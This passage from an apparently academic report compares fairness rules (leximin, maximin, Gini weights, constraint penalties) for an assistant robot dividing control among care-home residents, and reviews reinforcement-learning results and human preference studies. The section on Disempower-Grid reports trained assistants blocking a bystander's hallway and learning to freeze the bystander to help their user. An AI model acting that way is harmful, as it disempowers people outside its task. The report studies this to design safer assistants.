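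Goldilocks would be a poor rule for the care home, because it counts high levels as bad in themselves. If we apply it to bits of control instead of chances, policy 1 scores 2, the best possible score, and policy 2 scores 3.17. The robot would therefore level down by shutting the garden door. This isn't a problem for assemblies, where any chance taken from one volunteer goes to another.

Kurokawa and colleagues proved that, in the classroom system, no group of schools can all gain by misstating how many classrooms they need or which buildings they would accept. A school that makes a false request can only gain space that it doesn't want or cannot use. In an assembly, however, a false claim about someone's age or education changes which panels meet the quotas, and a seat is just as valuable to a person who lied as to one who told the truth.

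Control is closer to the assembly case. If Omar could appear 1 bit less capable than he is under every policy, the robot would read policy 2 as (2, 1, 5) and policy 3 as (1, 3, 5). The lowest levels would tie, and leximin over single policies would select policy 3 because its second-lowest level is higher. Omar would actually have 4 bits instead of 2, and Ines would have 1 instead of 2. Residents or their families might learn innocently that appearing less capable helps, by noticing that the robot spends more time with people who struggle.

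### Transparency and the choice of lottery

A lottery run inside a computer is hard to trust. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped the organizers convert the leximin lottery into a list of 1,000 panels, some repeated, and choose one by drawing three digits live from lottery machines. Volunteers could check their own chances by counting the panels they appeared on. Someone on 47 of the 1,000 had a 4.7% chance of being selected. Rounding the probabilities to thousandths made no meaningful difference to fairness in this case, and *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, 2021) found that the approach also worked on data from other assemblies.

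Many different lotteries can give volunteers the same chances of selection. De Azevedo and Gölz note that the leximin algorithm typically mixes only a few panels, so some volunteers may almost always be selected together and others almost never. They propose making the lottery as random as possible instead. One version gives every panel that meets the quotas an equal chance, and it worked for 78 of 86 real selection problems. Volunteers' chances are less equal under this version than under leximin, but more equal than under the Sortition Foundation's earlier method. Another version finds the most random lottery that gives each volunteer the same chance as leximin does.

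The same issue would arise with control. Suppose each of ten residents has an even chance of getting 4 bits or 1 bit. The robot could toss one coin for the whole home, so that everyone has 4 bits on half of all afternoons and 1 bit on the rest, or it could help five residents chosen at random each afternoon. Every resident's prospects are the same either way, so leximin over lotteries ranks the two equally. If residents can help one another, the second is clearly better, because someone in the building can always open a door.

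### Why chances are easier to equalize than control

Both systems equalize people's chances of getting something they either get or don't. These chances are all on the same scale from 0 to 1, and the algorithm can calculate them exactly from the lottery. A robot, by contrast, has to estimate each person's control, and the measure it uses can change who counts as worst off.

Choosing one assembly also has little effect on the options for the next. Balan and colleagues explicitly assume that an early action never changes what later actions will achieve. This assumption would often fail for control, which is largely about what people can do next. If policy 4 leaves Omar stiff from an afternoon in bed, policy 3 may no longer give him 4 bits the following day.

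Averaging control over a lottery also requires that people know the result before they act. Suppose a lift has two buttons, one for the garden and one for the kitchen, and the robot tosses a coin to decide which is which. A resident who knows the result has 1 bit of control because she can choose where to go, but a resident who doesn't know it has 0 bits because either button is equally likely to take her to the garden or the kitchen. Expected control is therefore 1 bit only if the robot announces the result first. In the care home, the robot would have to tell Ines, Omar and Ruth which policy it had drawn before they made plans for the afternoon.

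## Experiments with trained agents

In the care home example, a table lists how much control each policy gives each resident. A robot in a real building would have to learn this from experience. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. Its return is the total reward it collects over time. The experiment closest to the care home example involved two simulated people, an assistant and some boxes.

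### A user, a bystander and an assistant

Yang and colleagues posted Disempower-Grid, a collection of small simulated worlds, in November 2025 and later revised it. Each world is a grid of squares with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal square, and in some versions they have to touch a key first. Both can stand on the goal at once and neither's reward reduces the other's, so they aren't competing. But they can't move boxes or walk through each other, so one can block the other.

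The assistant works only for the user and doesn't know where either person wants to go. Its reward is an estimate of the user's empowerment, or one of three simpler measures of the user's options. In some worlds it has a body, so it must walk up to a box to push it, and people can't walk through it. In others it has no body and can move any box from anywhere.

To decide whether the assistant has harmed the bystander, Yang and colleagues compare it with a reference policy, an assistant that acts at random. If *J_B(π)* is the bystander's total empowerment over time under policy π, with later steps counting slightly less, then the bystander's loss is

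$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A).$$

A positive number means the bystander would have had more control with the random assistant. Disempowerment occurs when the trained assistant raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's.

The choice of reference policy matters because a random assistant also pushes boxes and blocks corridors. A bystander could lose no control relative to a random assistant and still have less than with no assistant. A control floor avoids this problem because it sets a level that doesn't depend on what another assistant would have done.

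The revised paper tested 100 layouts in each condition, and the assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of them, depending on the condition. The layouts make this harm likely. The program that generates them starts the user in a spot with few exits, puts boxes around it, and keeps the other boxes off the bystander's route, so the user begins with little control and the bystander with a lot. An ordinary home would probably produce lower rates, though some people in care homes can't get out of a room without help.

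### How the assistant did harm

In one layout, a box stood near a narrow hallway that the bystander needed. The assistant pushed the box to the right, which helped the user but blocked the hallway. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside instead. It could also pull the box back afterwards, but it never did, because its reward gave it no reason to.

Limiting the assistant's abilities didn't protect the bystander. When the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, it helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much. An assistant without a body, which can't block anyone by standing in the way, also disempowered the bystander.

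In another version, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps. It learned to do this, and did it more often as training went on, although its reward depended only on the user's empowerment. This was probably because a frozen bystander can't get in the user's way. In the care home, a robot that served only Ines might discover that policy 4, which locks the ward, helps her, even if no one had told it that Omar and Ruth were obstacles.

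### Adding the bystander's control to the objective

Yang and colleagues also trained assistants to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. They used 110 versions of the hallway layout that differed only in the positions of the key and the goals. The assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't block it with the box.

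In those 106 layouts, the assistant that maximized the sum mostly stopped harming the bystander. The paper reports that the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the other 48%, but an appendix to the first version reverses these figures, with a rise in 51 layouts and no rise in 55. Where empowerment rose, it was only about 2% higher than with a random assistant. Elsewhere it was 0.6% lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

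With this assistant, the user earned significantly less reward across the 106 layouts than with an assistant of their own, while the bystander earned significantly more. In the original hallway layout, both people still had more empowerment and more reward than with a random assistant. Yang and colleagues leave open whether this trade-off is a good one, since that depends on whose interests the assistant should serve.

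### What a maximin or leximin version would test

The paper reports no tests of an assistant that maximizes the lower of the two people's empowerment or uses leximin. The results for the sum suggest that both rules are worth testing. The user starts out trapped and is usually the worse off of the two, so a rule that puts the worse-off person first might restore some of what the user lost under the sum.

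Suppose the trapped user has 0.5 bits of control and the bystander has 2, and the assistant has four options.

| What the assistant does | User | Bystander | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Steps aside | 1.2 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Pushes the box partway into the hallway | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Pushes the box right across the hallway | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

An assistant that serves only the user has no preference among the last three, which is how the bystander in the experiment got stuck. Maximin rules out blocking the hallway completely but ranks stepping aside and pushing the box partway equally, because the user has the lowest level of control in both cases. Under both leximin and the sum, the assistant steps aside.

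To tell leximin from the sum, we need a layout where the assistant can free the user only by blocking the hallway. The sum is then higher for waiting (2.5) than for blocking (2.1), so an assistant that maximizes it leaves the user trapped. Maximin and leximin both favor blocking, because the lowest individual value is 0.9 with blocking and 0.5 with waiting. An experiment with many such layouts would show how often these cases come up and how much reward each person gains or loses under each rule.

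Training one assistant in one layout takes about three minutes on a single graphics card, so running the experiment on 100 layouts would take about five hours. The simplest design would reward the assistant at every step with the lower of the two people's empowerment values. The experiment would still not test the main worry about leximin, that one person's tiny gain can outweigh the losses of many others. Testing that requires several bystanders, and Yang and colleagues point out that the assistant would then have to know what actions each of them can take.

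### Training for the lowest return

If the designer cares about long-run returns rather than each step, it is harder to train an agent to follow maximin than to maximize a total. An agent that maximizes a total can receive a reward after every action. Under maximin, the result depends on who ends up with the lowest return, so a single action has no fixed reward.

Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, get around this with weights that change during training. Each person or goal *k* has a weight *w_k*, and the weights add up to 1. If the agent may act at random, then

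$$\max_\pi \min_k J_k(\pi) = \min_w \max_\pi \sum_k w_k J_k(\pi),$$

where *J_k* is the return for *k*. The right-hand side contains only weighted totals, which ordinary methods can maximize. The agent learns to do well under the current weights, then moves weight away from those with high returns and towards those with low ones, and repeats the process.

In the care home, the process settles with half the weight on Ines, half on Omar and none on Ruth, the same weights reached by the leximin solver that relied on a program for maximizing totals. That solver could get the best policy directly from its program, but a learning agent has to estimate how the best attainable total would change if the weights changed. Park and colleagues do this by making 20 copies of the agent's network, training each briefly under slightly different weights, and fitting a line through the results.

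### Why the best policy may be random

Finding the right weights isn't enough. When Ines and Omar each have half the weight, policies 3 and 4 both score 2.5, so the robot has no reason to choose one over the other. If it settled on policy 3, Ines would have 1 bit every day.

Park and colleagues illustrate this with a world that has one state and three actions. The first action gives 3 points to one goal, the second gives 3 points to the other, and the third gives 1 point to each. The right weights are one half each, so the first two actions score 1.5 and the third scores 1. An agent that always takes the same one of the first two actions leaves the other goal with nothing. If it tosses a coin between them at each step, each goal gets 1.5 points per step on average, which is more than the 1 point each gets from the third action, which treats them equally.

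Their solution is to pay the agent a small bonus for being unpredictable. When two actions score equally, the bonus makes it choose between them evenly. The size of the bonus depends on a parameter α, and the agent takes each of the first two actions with probability

$$\frac{1}{2+e^{-1/(2\alpha)}}.$$

At α = 0.1, the value in their traffic experiment, this is 49.8% each, and the agent wastes only about one step in 300 on the third action.

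For goals that accumulate over thousands of steps, tossing a coin at every step is close to taking turns, and both goals will almost certainly end up with about half the points. In the care home, where the floors apply to every afternoon, a coin toss gives everyone a fair chance but leaves somebody with a bad result each day. The method can't aim for a fair result each day instead. Suppose Ruth weren't there and the robot had to choose among (2, 2), (1, 4) and (4, 1) for Ines and Omar. With any weights that sum to 1, at least one of (1, 4) and (4, 1) scores 2.5 or more, while (2, 2) always scores 2. An agent trained on weighted totals would therefore never learn to give both of them 2 bits every afternoon.

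### Between the average and the minimum

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier trained agents on a compromise between the average and maximin, called the generalized Gini welfare function. It sorts people's levels from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum in which the lowest has the largest weight:

$$G = w_1 c_{(1)} + w_2 c_{(2)} + \dots + w_n c_{(n)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_n > 0.$$

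Here *c*₍₁₎ is the lowest level, *c*₍₂₎ the next, and so on. If the weights are nearly equal, the formula approximates the plain average. It approaches maximin if the first weight is nearly 1 and the others nearly 0, and leximin if each weight is far larger than the next. Unlike in Park and colleagues' method, the designer fixes the weights in advance and assigns them to positions in the ranking, not to particular people. The network learns to predict each person's return separately, and the weights then determine how strongly each prediction influences the next change to the agent's behavior.

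The table applies several sets of weights to the care home.

| Weights, from lowest to highest level | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 3 | 3.33 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 : 2 : 1 | 2 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 1.43 | 2 or 3 |
| 16 : 4 : 1 | 2 | 2.14 | 1.76 | 1.14 | 2 |
| Only the lowest counts | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 |

Siddique and colleagues made each weight half the previous one, which produces a tie between policies 2 and 3. If each weight were more than three times the next, the full ranking would match leximin's.

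If the robot can choose at random, it can score higher than it would with policy 3 or policy 4 alone. With weights of 4:2:1, tossing a coin between the two scores 2.57, so the robot would learn to choose this way.

These weights also treat a person who is hard to help differently than Heitzig and Potham's aggregate does. In the earlier example with six hours, where Ines gains a tenth as much from each hour as the others do, weights of 4 : 2 : 1 give her no time. She gets none until each weight is about 5.9 times the next, and above that she gets all six hours. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate gave her one hour at a moderate setting and more as inequality aversion rose. Gini weights can't produce this gradual change here because Ines's weight depends only on her being last, not on how far behind she is.

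The number of people also matters, because in large groups, making each weight half the one before is already close to leximin. In one of Siddique and colleagues' tasks, 16 computers shared a network. With these weights, the computer with the lowest level gets half of the total weight, and the eight with the highest levels together get less than 0.4%.

### What the lowest gained and the average lost

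Siddique and colleagues tested their agents on three simulated tasks. In the simplest, the agent manages two endangered species, sea otters and the abalone they eat, by measures such as introducing otters or preventing poaching. The researchers adapted three standard learning methods and ran each 50 times. In every case, the Gini version ended with a higher density of the scarcer species and less inequality than the standard version, but a lower total.

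In the second task, the agent controlled the traffic lights at a junction of four roads. The Gini versions made waiting times more equal across the roads but raised the average. Siddique and colleagues describe this loss as limited. In the third task, with the 16 computers, the Gini versions again divided bandwidth more equally than the standard ones.

Park and colleagues later compared an agent that maximizes the average return, one that uses their changing weights, and one that maximizes the lowest return within each run. The table gives the lowest return, with the total in brackets for two-goal tasks.

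| Task | Average | Changing weights | Lowest within each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species conservation | 4 (91) | 27 (65) | 22 (51) |
| Collecting two kinds of item | 0.76 (3.32) | 0.96 (3.84) | 0.60 (1.24) |
| Traffic lights | −2,397 | −1,455 | −1,837 |

The species task has the clearest trade-off. The agent that maximized the average let one species fall to 4 while the other rose to 87. Changing weights produced 27 and 38, so the scarcer species did almost seven times as well but the total fell by 29%.

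Collecting items involved no real conflict, because an agent with enough time can pick up everything. Changing weights did better there even on the total, which shows that they helped the agent learn but doesn't show that fairness can be achieved without lowering the total.

In the traffic task, returns are negative because they measure waiting. Four times as many cars came from the north and south as from the east and west. Adjusting the roads' weights brought the worst road's return 39% closer to zero. By the end, the north and south roads together had 73% of the weight. When Park and colleagues turned off the weight adjustments and changed nothing else, the gap between the busy and quiet roads widened again.

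The last column points to a problem with training a robot directly on maximin. In the collecting task, the lowest return is zero until the agent has found both kinds of item. An untrained agent rarely does this by accident, so it seldom receives any reward to learn from. A robot rewarded only for the lowest level of control would have the same problem whenever one resident was stuck at 0 bits. It could spend months trying things out with Omar and Ruth without any sign that it had helped.

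None of these tasks measured anyone's control. The returns for animals, cars and collected items come straight from the simulation, but a robot would have to estimate control while still learning how to act.

### Remembering who has already had help

A more recent method lets people choose the weights after training. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) train one network that takes the Gini weights as an input and learns suitable behavior for the whole range of weights. A care home could then compare several degrees of priority for the worst off without retraining its robot each time.

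They also give the agent a memory of how much each person has received so far. In their example, the first person already has 10 points, the second has none, and the agent can give them either (0, 10) or (5, 5). The first option is clearly better because it brings the totals to (10, 10), while the second brings them to (15, 5). The second option seems fairer only if past points are ignored.

The same thing could happen in the care home. Suppose the robot uses policy 4, which favors Ines, in the morning and plans to compensate Omar with policy 3 in the afternoon. If it reconsiders at lunchtime and applies leximin to the afternoon alone, it chooses policy 2, and the day's totals are (6, 3, 6). If it remembers the morning, it keeps to policy 3, and the totals are (5, 5, 6). A robot without a memory could therefore abandon a fair plan halfway through. The 2020 paper had also described this problem,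 with a case where the best policy from the starting point stops being the best one later.

Memory matters less if we care only about expected returns. Siddique and colleagues proved in 2020 that some policy that acts at random and ignores the past is always among the best by that standard. The 2026 result is consistent with this, because it shows only that an agent with a memory can do at least as well. In practice, memory helps in single runs, where the agent can still correct for luck that may have favored one person. But a robot with a memory is also more likely to treat a good afternoon as compensation for a bad one, which isn't allowed when the floors apply to every afternoon.

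Siddique and colleagues tested three versions of their method on the two species, a grid with gold, gems and stones to collect, and an online shop that advertises seven products. All three versions had higher Gini scores than three existing methods on every task. In the species task, the version with both memory and randomness raised the lower of the two densities the most. On the grid, it gathered more in total than the simpler versions but divided it less equally, so a higher Gini score doesn't always mean more equality. The comparison also doesn't isolate how much fairness reduces the average, because the existing methods were learning many policies for different preferences, not simply maximizing the average.

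### When no policy meets every constraint

The work described so far treats fairness as the agent's objective, but control floors are constraints. A separate branch of reinforcement learning handles constraints by training the agent to maximize its reward while keeping certain quantities within limits. These limits usually apply to expected totals, so a robot trained this way could meet Omar's 4-bit floor by giving him 1 bit one day and 7 the next.

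A common method gives each constraint a multiplier, a price that the agent pays for breaking it. For control floors, the price *λᵢ* of each missing bit changes after every round of training:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \alpha\,(f_i - c_i)\big).$$

The parameter α sets how fast the weights change. The weight on Ines's control rises when she is below her floor, so the robot gives her more priority, and falls once she is above it. When some policy meets every floor, the weights can settle and the robot goes back to the laundry.

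When the floors can't all be met at once, the penalties per missing bit never settle. Ines and Omar are 4 bits short between them under policies 1 and 2, and 3 bits short under policies 3 and 4. If α is 0.1, the sum of their two penalties therefore rises by at least 0.3 every round, whatever the robot does. After a thousand rounds the sum is at least 300, so for at least one of them the robot loses at least 150 points of reward per missing bit. By then its other aims no longer affect what it does, so it doesn't do the laundry.

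A designer who instead writes a penalty into the reward is still choosing a fallback rule, perhaps without noticing. If the penalty is a large, fixed number of points for every missing bit, the robot will choose the policy with the smallest total shortfall, which in the care home is policy 3. Penalizing only the largest shortfall amounts to maximin on shortfalls, which leaves policies 1 and 2 tied. The robot's own reward then breaks the tie, so Ruth stays indoors if opening the garden door lowers that reward even slightly.

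The size of a fixed penalty is also hard to get right. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying within a narrower safe area. With a penalty of 1, the robot ran outside the safe area far more than the limit allowed, while with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

### A recovery step

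Achiam and colleagues' own method works out new multipliers from scratch at every update, and looks only for small changes to the agent's behavior that should keep it within the limits. Sometimes a bad update leaves the agent so far outside a limit that no small change can bring it back. The method then ignores the reward and changes the settings of the agent's network by

$$\Delta = -s\,M^{-1}v, \qquad \text{with } s \text{ as large as } \tfrac12\,\Delta^{T}M\,\Delta \le \delta \text{ allows}.$$

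The vector *v* is the direction in which the violation grows fastest, *M* measures how strongly each setting affects behavior, and δ caps how far behavior may change in one step. The agent reduces the violation as fast as δ allows, then goes back to earning reward once a step within δ can meet the limit again.

This is a fallback rule for a temporary problem with a single constraint, the only kind in the experiments. If the constraint could never be met, the agent would get as close as possible and never return to its task. With several floors, the step isn't well defined, because the fastest way to reduce Ines's shortfall leads towards policy 4, while the fastest way to reduce Omar's leads towards policy 3. Somebody has to decide how to combine them, and maximin and leximin were supposed to be rules for doing that.

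### The closest constraints that can be met

In *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (June 2026) studied constraints that conflict permanently. In imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert's recorded actions, and engineers sometimes add constraints because the expert isn't always safe. They used a method that combines multipliers with a penalty on squared violations. Earlier work had shown that when the constraints conflict and the problem has a suitable mathematical form, this method approaches the "closest feasible problem", in which the constraints are relaxed by the smallest amount that makes them possible to meet.

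The method measures that amount as a distance, by adding up the squares of the violations. For control floors, this is the squared-shortfall rule without the extra penalty for each person below the floor. Applying all three rules to the care home shows that this one falls between using the total shortfall and using the largest. In the right-hand columns, the robot can mix policies, and we calculate shortfalls from each person's average control.

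| What the robot minimizes | Best single policy | Best mixture | Average control (Ines, Omar, Ruth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total shortfall | 3 | Policy 3 every time | 1, 4, 5 |
| Squared shortfalls | 2 | Policy 3 62% of the time, policy 4 38% | 2.1, 2.9, 3.5 |
| Largest shortfall | 1 or 2 | Policies 3 and 4 equally often | 2.5, 2.5, 3 |

(For the total shortfall, using policy 4 up to a quarter of the time does equally well.)

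Andrews and colleagues contribute a method that lets some constraints take priority over others. During training, the penalty for breaking a less important constraint shrinks relative to the penalty for breaking a more important one. They prove that the agent then meets the important constraints exactly, breaks the others as little as possible, and copies the expert as closely as those two requirements allow. The proof assumes that all the important constraints can be met together.

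One experiment used a simulated car that learns from an imperfect driver. A pedestrian sometimes steps onto a crossing with little warning. One constraint requires the car to brake hard enough to stop in time, and another limits how sharply it may accelerate or brake. When the pedestrian appears late, the car can't satisfy both.

| Driver | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| The expert whom the car learned from | 18% |
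| Car with only the limit on acceleration | 31% |
| Car with both constraints treated equally | 14% |
| Car with pedestrian safety first | 0% |

Treating the constraints equally produced a compromise in which the car broke both of them less than the expert did. It still hit pedestrians, because braking almost hard enough often doesn't prevent a collision. Getting closer to a control floor without reaching it could also be of limited help if a resident with 3 bits of control can do little more than one with 2.

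Applying priority levels directly to the care home would mean ranking the residents, so that the robot protects Ines's floor before Omar's, which few people would accept. But a designer could rank levels of control instead, and require 2 bits for everyone before trying to reach 4 bits for anyone. The robot would then choose policy 2, as it would under the two-threshold version of headcount. This matches leximin's choice without giving the worst-off person absolute priority at every level. If the robot can't give everyone 2 bits, the same conflict arises at that lower level and the designer needs another fallback rule.

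## Studies of which rule people choose

A designer who can't settle on a fallback rule by argument could ask people which one they would choose. Researchers have run such experiments since the 1980s, mostly to test Rawls's prediction that people who don't know their own position would choose maximin. When the options include a guaranteed minimum, most people prefer it to maximin. This supports having a floor, but it doesn't show what people would want if it were impossible to keep everyone above it.

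### Groups that chose how to divide income

In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) found that groups of volunteers could agree on a principle for distributing income, but they did not choose Rawls's. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) gives the fullest account of this work, covering 98 sessions at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw.

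Each session had five students. They read about four principles and took a test to show that they understood them. The handbook illustrated the principles with four imaginary societies:

| Society | Lowest income | Highest income | Average | Principle that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $32,000 | $20,750 | Highest average |
| 2 | $13,000 | $28,000 | $19,150 | Highest average with a gap of at most $15,000 between top and bottom |
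| 3 | $14,000 | $31,000 | $19,850 | Highest average with a floor of $14,000 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $21,000 | $18,050 | Highest floor (maximin) |

The students then discussed the principles for about 25 minutes on average and voted by secret ballot. In most versions, the experimenters applied the winning principle to a set of distributions that the students hadn't seen, assigned each student to an income class at random, and paid them accordingly. The random assignment served as a veil of ignorance.

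In 81 sessions, the group chose a principle.

| Principle | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average above a guaranteed floor | 63 | 78% |
| Highest average | 10 | 12% |
| Highest average within a limited range | 7 | 9% |
| Highest floor | 1 | 1% |

Another seven groups, all in Warsaw, failed to agree. The organizers there had mistakenly asked for a vote after five minutes and ended the session if it wasn't unanimous.

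Frohlich and Oppenheimer also tried to make the worst outcome more frightening. In some sessions they credited each student with $40 and had the group choose how to distribute losses from it, expecting this to draw attention to the lowest position. None of these 22 groups chose maximin. Six chose the highest average, compared with 4 of the other 59.

In *Principles of Distributive Justice*, which reports the Warsaw sessions separately, Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa (1991) found that individual students ranked the average with a floor highest and maximin lowest. In *A Fair Share*, a later replication, Jackson and Hill (1995) also found agreement within groups and little support for maximin. But their students were less confident than the American ones and changed their minds during the experiment, so these preferences may not be very firm.

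### Why most groups preferred a floor to maximin

Transcripts of the discussions show that students didn't want anyone to go without food or shelter, but also worried that too high a floor would discourage work. One student liked the idea of making the lowest income as high as possible, but then asked, "why should I work?" An average with a floor seemed to offer protection without limiting what people could earn.

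The concern about work hardly applies in the care home. Ruth doesn't earn her 5 bits of control, and she won't stop walking just because the robot is helping Ines. Part of the students' objection to maximin would therefore disappear, which weakens the case for applying their verdict to control.

Another part of the objection still applies. Maximin requires moving from society 3 to society 4, which raises the lowest income by $1,000 but cuts the highest by $10,000 and the average by $1,800. Someone who rejects the move for this reason could also object to ranking policy 2 above policy 3, because Omar loses more than Ines gains.

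Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who compared a floor to fire insurance. People insure a house because losing it would be a calamity, which is different from wanting to make the worst outcome as good as possible no matter what else they give up. In the care home, this reasoning can favor the headcount rule. Someone with an equal chance of being each resident has a two-in-three chance of falling below 4 bits under policy 2, but only a one-in-three chance under policy 3. But someone who thinks 1 bit is much worse than 2 might still choose policy 2. Both people could have voted for a floor in the experiment, so we can't infer from the 78% which fallback rule the students would have preferred.

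### The fallback that experimenters imposed

According to the students' handbook, if a group named a floor that none of the available distributions could guarantee, it would get the distribution with the highest floor. The experimenters therefore used maximin as the fallback rule.

Groups that voted for a floor had agreed to this as part of the package, but nobody asked them to compare it with headcount or total shortfall. Nor is it obvious that they expected it to matter. In North America, the average floor was between about $10,000 and $11,300, depending on the university, and many of the practice distributions could meet a floor like that. The Polish groups were more ambitious, with a median floor of $21,600. No practice distribution in the published handbook guarantees more than $15,000, so a floor that high would have triggered the fallback if the final distributions had been similar.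 (The handbook warned that they might not be.)

*Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, 2012) later adapted the design to study how men and women take part in discussions, and used a different fallback. The study's online appendix, *The Deliberative Justice Project*, describes 94 groups with 470 members, including students and people from the surrounding communities. Members earned money by correcting spelling mistakes, then redistributed it under the principle they had chosen. If a group couldn't afford its floor, the experimenters reset the floor to 80% of the group's average income.

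This was also how the handbook defined "maximize the floor", one of the principles on the ballot, so a group that set its floor too high would get a principle it had just voted against. Before the discussion, only about 10% of participants in the 64 groups with both men and women had ranked that principle first, while about 15% had preferred no redistribution. Even this low support was for the 80% rule, which is milder than strict maximin. Strict maximin would divide a fixed amount of money equally.

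Frohlich and Oppenheimer had used the same spelling task in some of their sessions to see how people behaved once a principle applied to them. People who received money from others worked harder in later rounds if their group had chosen the principle, but worked less if the experimenters had imposed it. A care home might therefore have a practical reason to involve residents in choosing a fallback rule, whichever one they prefer.

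### Choosing a drink for two guests

Maximin does better in experiments where a guaranteed floor isn't one of the options. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked people which drink a hotel manager should serve to two guests. Each participant saw 20 tables showing how much each guest would enjoy four drinks. One table was equivalent to this:

| Drink | One guest's enjoyment | Other guest's enjoyment | Rule that selects it |
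|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | Smallest inequality |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | Maximin |
| 3 | 4 | 11 | Highest total |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | Maximax (the highest individual level) |

Since several rules often favor the same drink, Gates and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much each rule contributed to people's choices. The probability of choosing drink *k* is

$$P(k) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_q \theta_q F_q(k)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\sum_q \theta_q F_q(j)\big)}, \qquad \theta_q \ge 0, \quad \sum_q \theta_q = 1.$$

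Here *F_q(k)* is the drink's score under rule *q*, divided by the best score in the table, and *θ_q* is the weight of that rule.

The experiment had five versions, with 33 to 36 people in each. In four of them, participants chose for two other people. The manager was the participant in one of these four versions and a robot in the other three. In two of the robot versions, the instructions described the guests as friends or as strangers. When Gates and colleagues pooled the choices within each version, maximin received all the weight in all four.

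The result shows that maximin described people's choices better than any of the other three rules did, but not that everyone followed it. Because the weights must add up to 1, the model can't give any choice a very high probability. Even with all the weight on maximin, it gives drink 2 in the table a probability of only 33%, compared with 25% if people chose at random.

In the fifth version, participants imagined being one of the guests without knowing which. The weights were 0.52 for maximin and 0.48 for the highest total, so this veil of ignorance made people favour maximin less than when they chose for others.

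None of these results can distinguish support for maximin from support for a floor. Someone who wanted both guests to have at least 5 units of enjoyment, and the highest total after that, would choose drink 2, which is also the maximin choice. With a minimum of 4, the same person would choose drink 3 and appear to be maximizing the total. Scenarios with only two guests also leave out the hardest cases for maximin, in which the rule favors a small gain for one person over losses to many.

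In further experiments, participants chose two or three drinks in a row for the same guests. They mostly tried to raise the lower of the guests' totals over the whole series rather than applying maximin to each drink separately. This is sensible for serving drinks, but it wouldn't suit floors that apply to every afternoon.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) came closest to studying how an AI system should treat several people, in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies about harvesting trees. Each participant was in a group of four with three computer programs, and some fields had far fewer trees than others. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible by working in the richest fields. Some participants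 knew which field they would have, while others chose behind a veil of ignorance.

| Study | What was different | Odds of choosing to help the worst off, veil compared with no veil |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 9.3 times |
| 2 | Larger sample | 2.6 times |
| 3 | Participants played the game in real time | 2.2 times |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 times |
| 5 | Labels said only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant difference |

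For example, odds 2.6 times as high would raise support from 50% to 72%. Most people behind the veil chose to help the worst off. Participants in the fifth study still saw charts of what each principle would do, but there was no clear effect, which suggests that the wording matters. An instruction to help "the players who are most disadvantaged" may encourage people to think about fairness in a way that a chart doesn't.

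Weidinger and colleagues then asked participants to choose again, this time knowing they would have a different field. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst off but would now gain by switching, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. The veil didn't make people more likely to keep the principle of maximizing the harvest. Only 29% of those who had chosen it behind the veil kept it when it went against their interests.

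References to fairness in people's explanations predicted their choices behind the veil much better than their attitudes to risk did. In the first study, references to fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices, and attitudes to risk for 6.5%. People gave these explanations after choosing, though, so some may have been justifying a decision they had made for other reasons.

The veil appears to have opposite effects in the harvesting and drinks experiments, but the comparison groups were different. Weidinger and colleagues compared people behind the veil with people who knew what they stood to gain, whereas Gates and colleagues compared them with outsiders who stood to gain nothing. The veil may reduce selfishness in the first comparison and introduce a personal stake in the second. A home might therefore get a different answer if it asks its staff to choose a rule than if it asks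 future residents.

Helping the worst off in the harvesting game differs slightly from maximin. In the real-time version, the assistant mostly helped the two players with the poorest fields, so it didn't give absolute priority to one person. Participants also couldn't choose a guaranteed minimum, so someone who favored one would probably have chosen to help the worst off as the closest option. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing mixed principles that combine a guaranteed minimum with maximizing.

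Simulating people with AI agents is a poor substitute for asking them. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of agents based on language models. Like the human groups, the agents favored the highest average with a floor, but they agreed on it much more often. Their judgments also changed with the model and with the language used to describe their characters. A robot that consulted simulated residents could therefore report a consensus that real residents don't share.

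### The missing study

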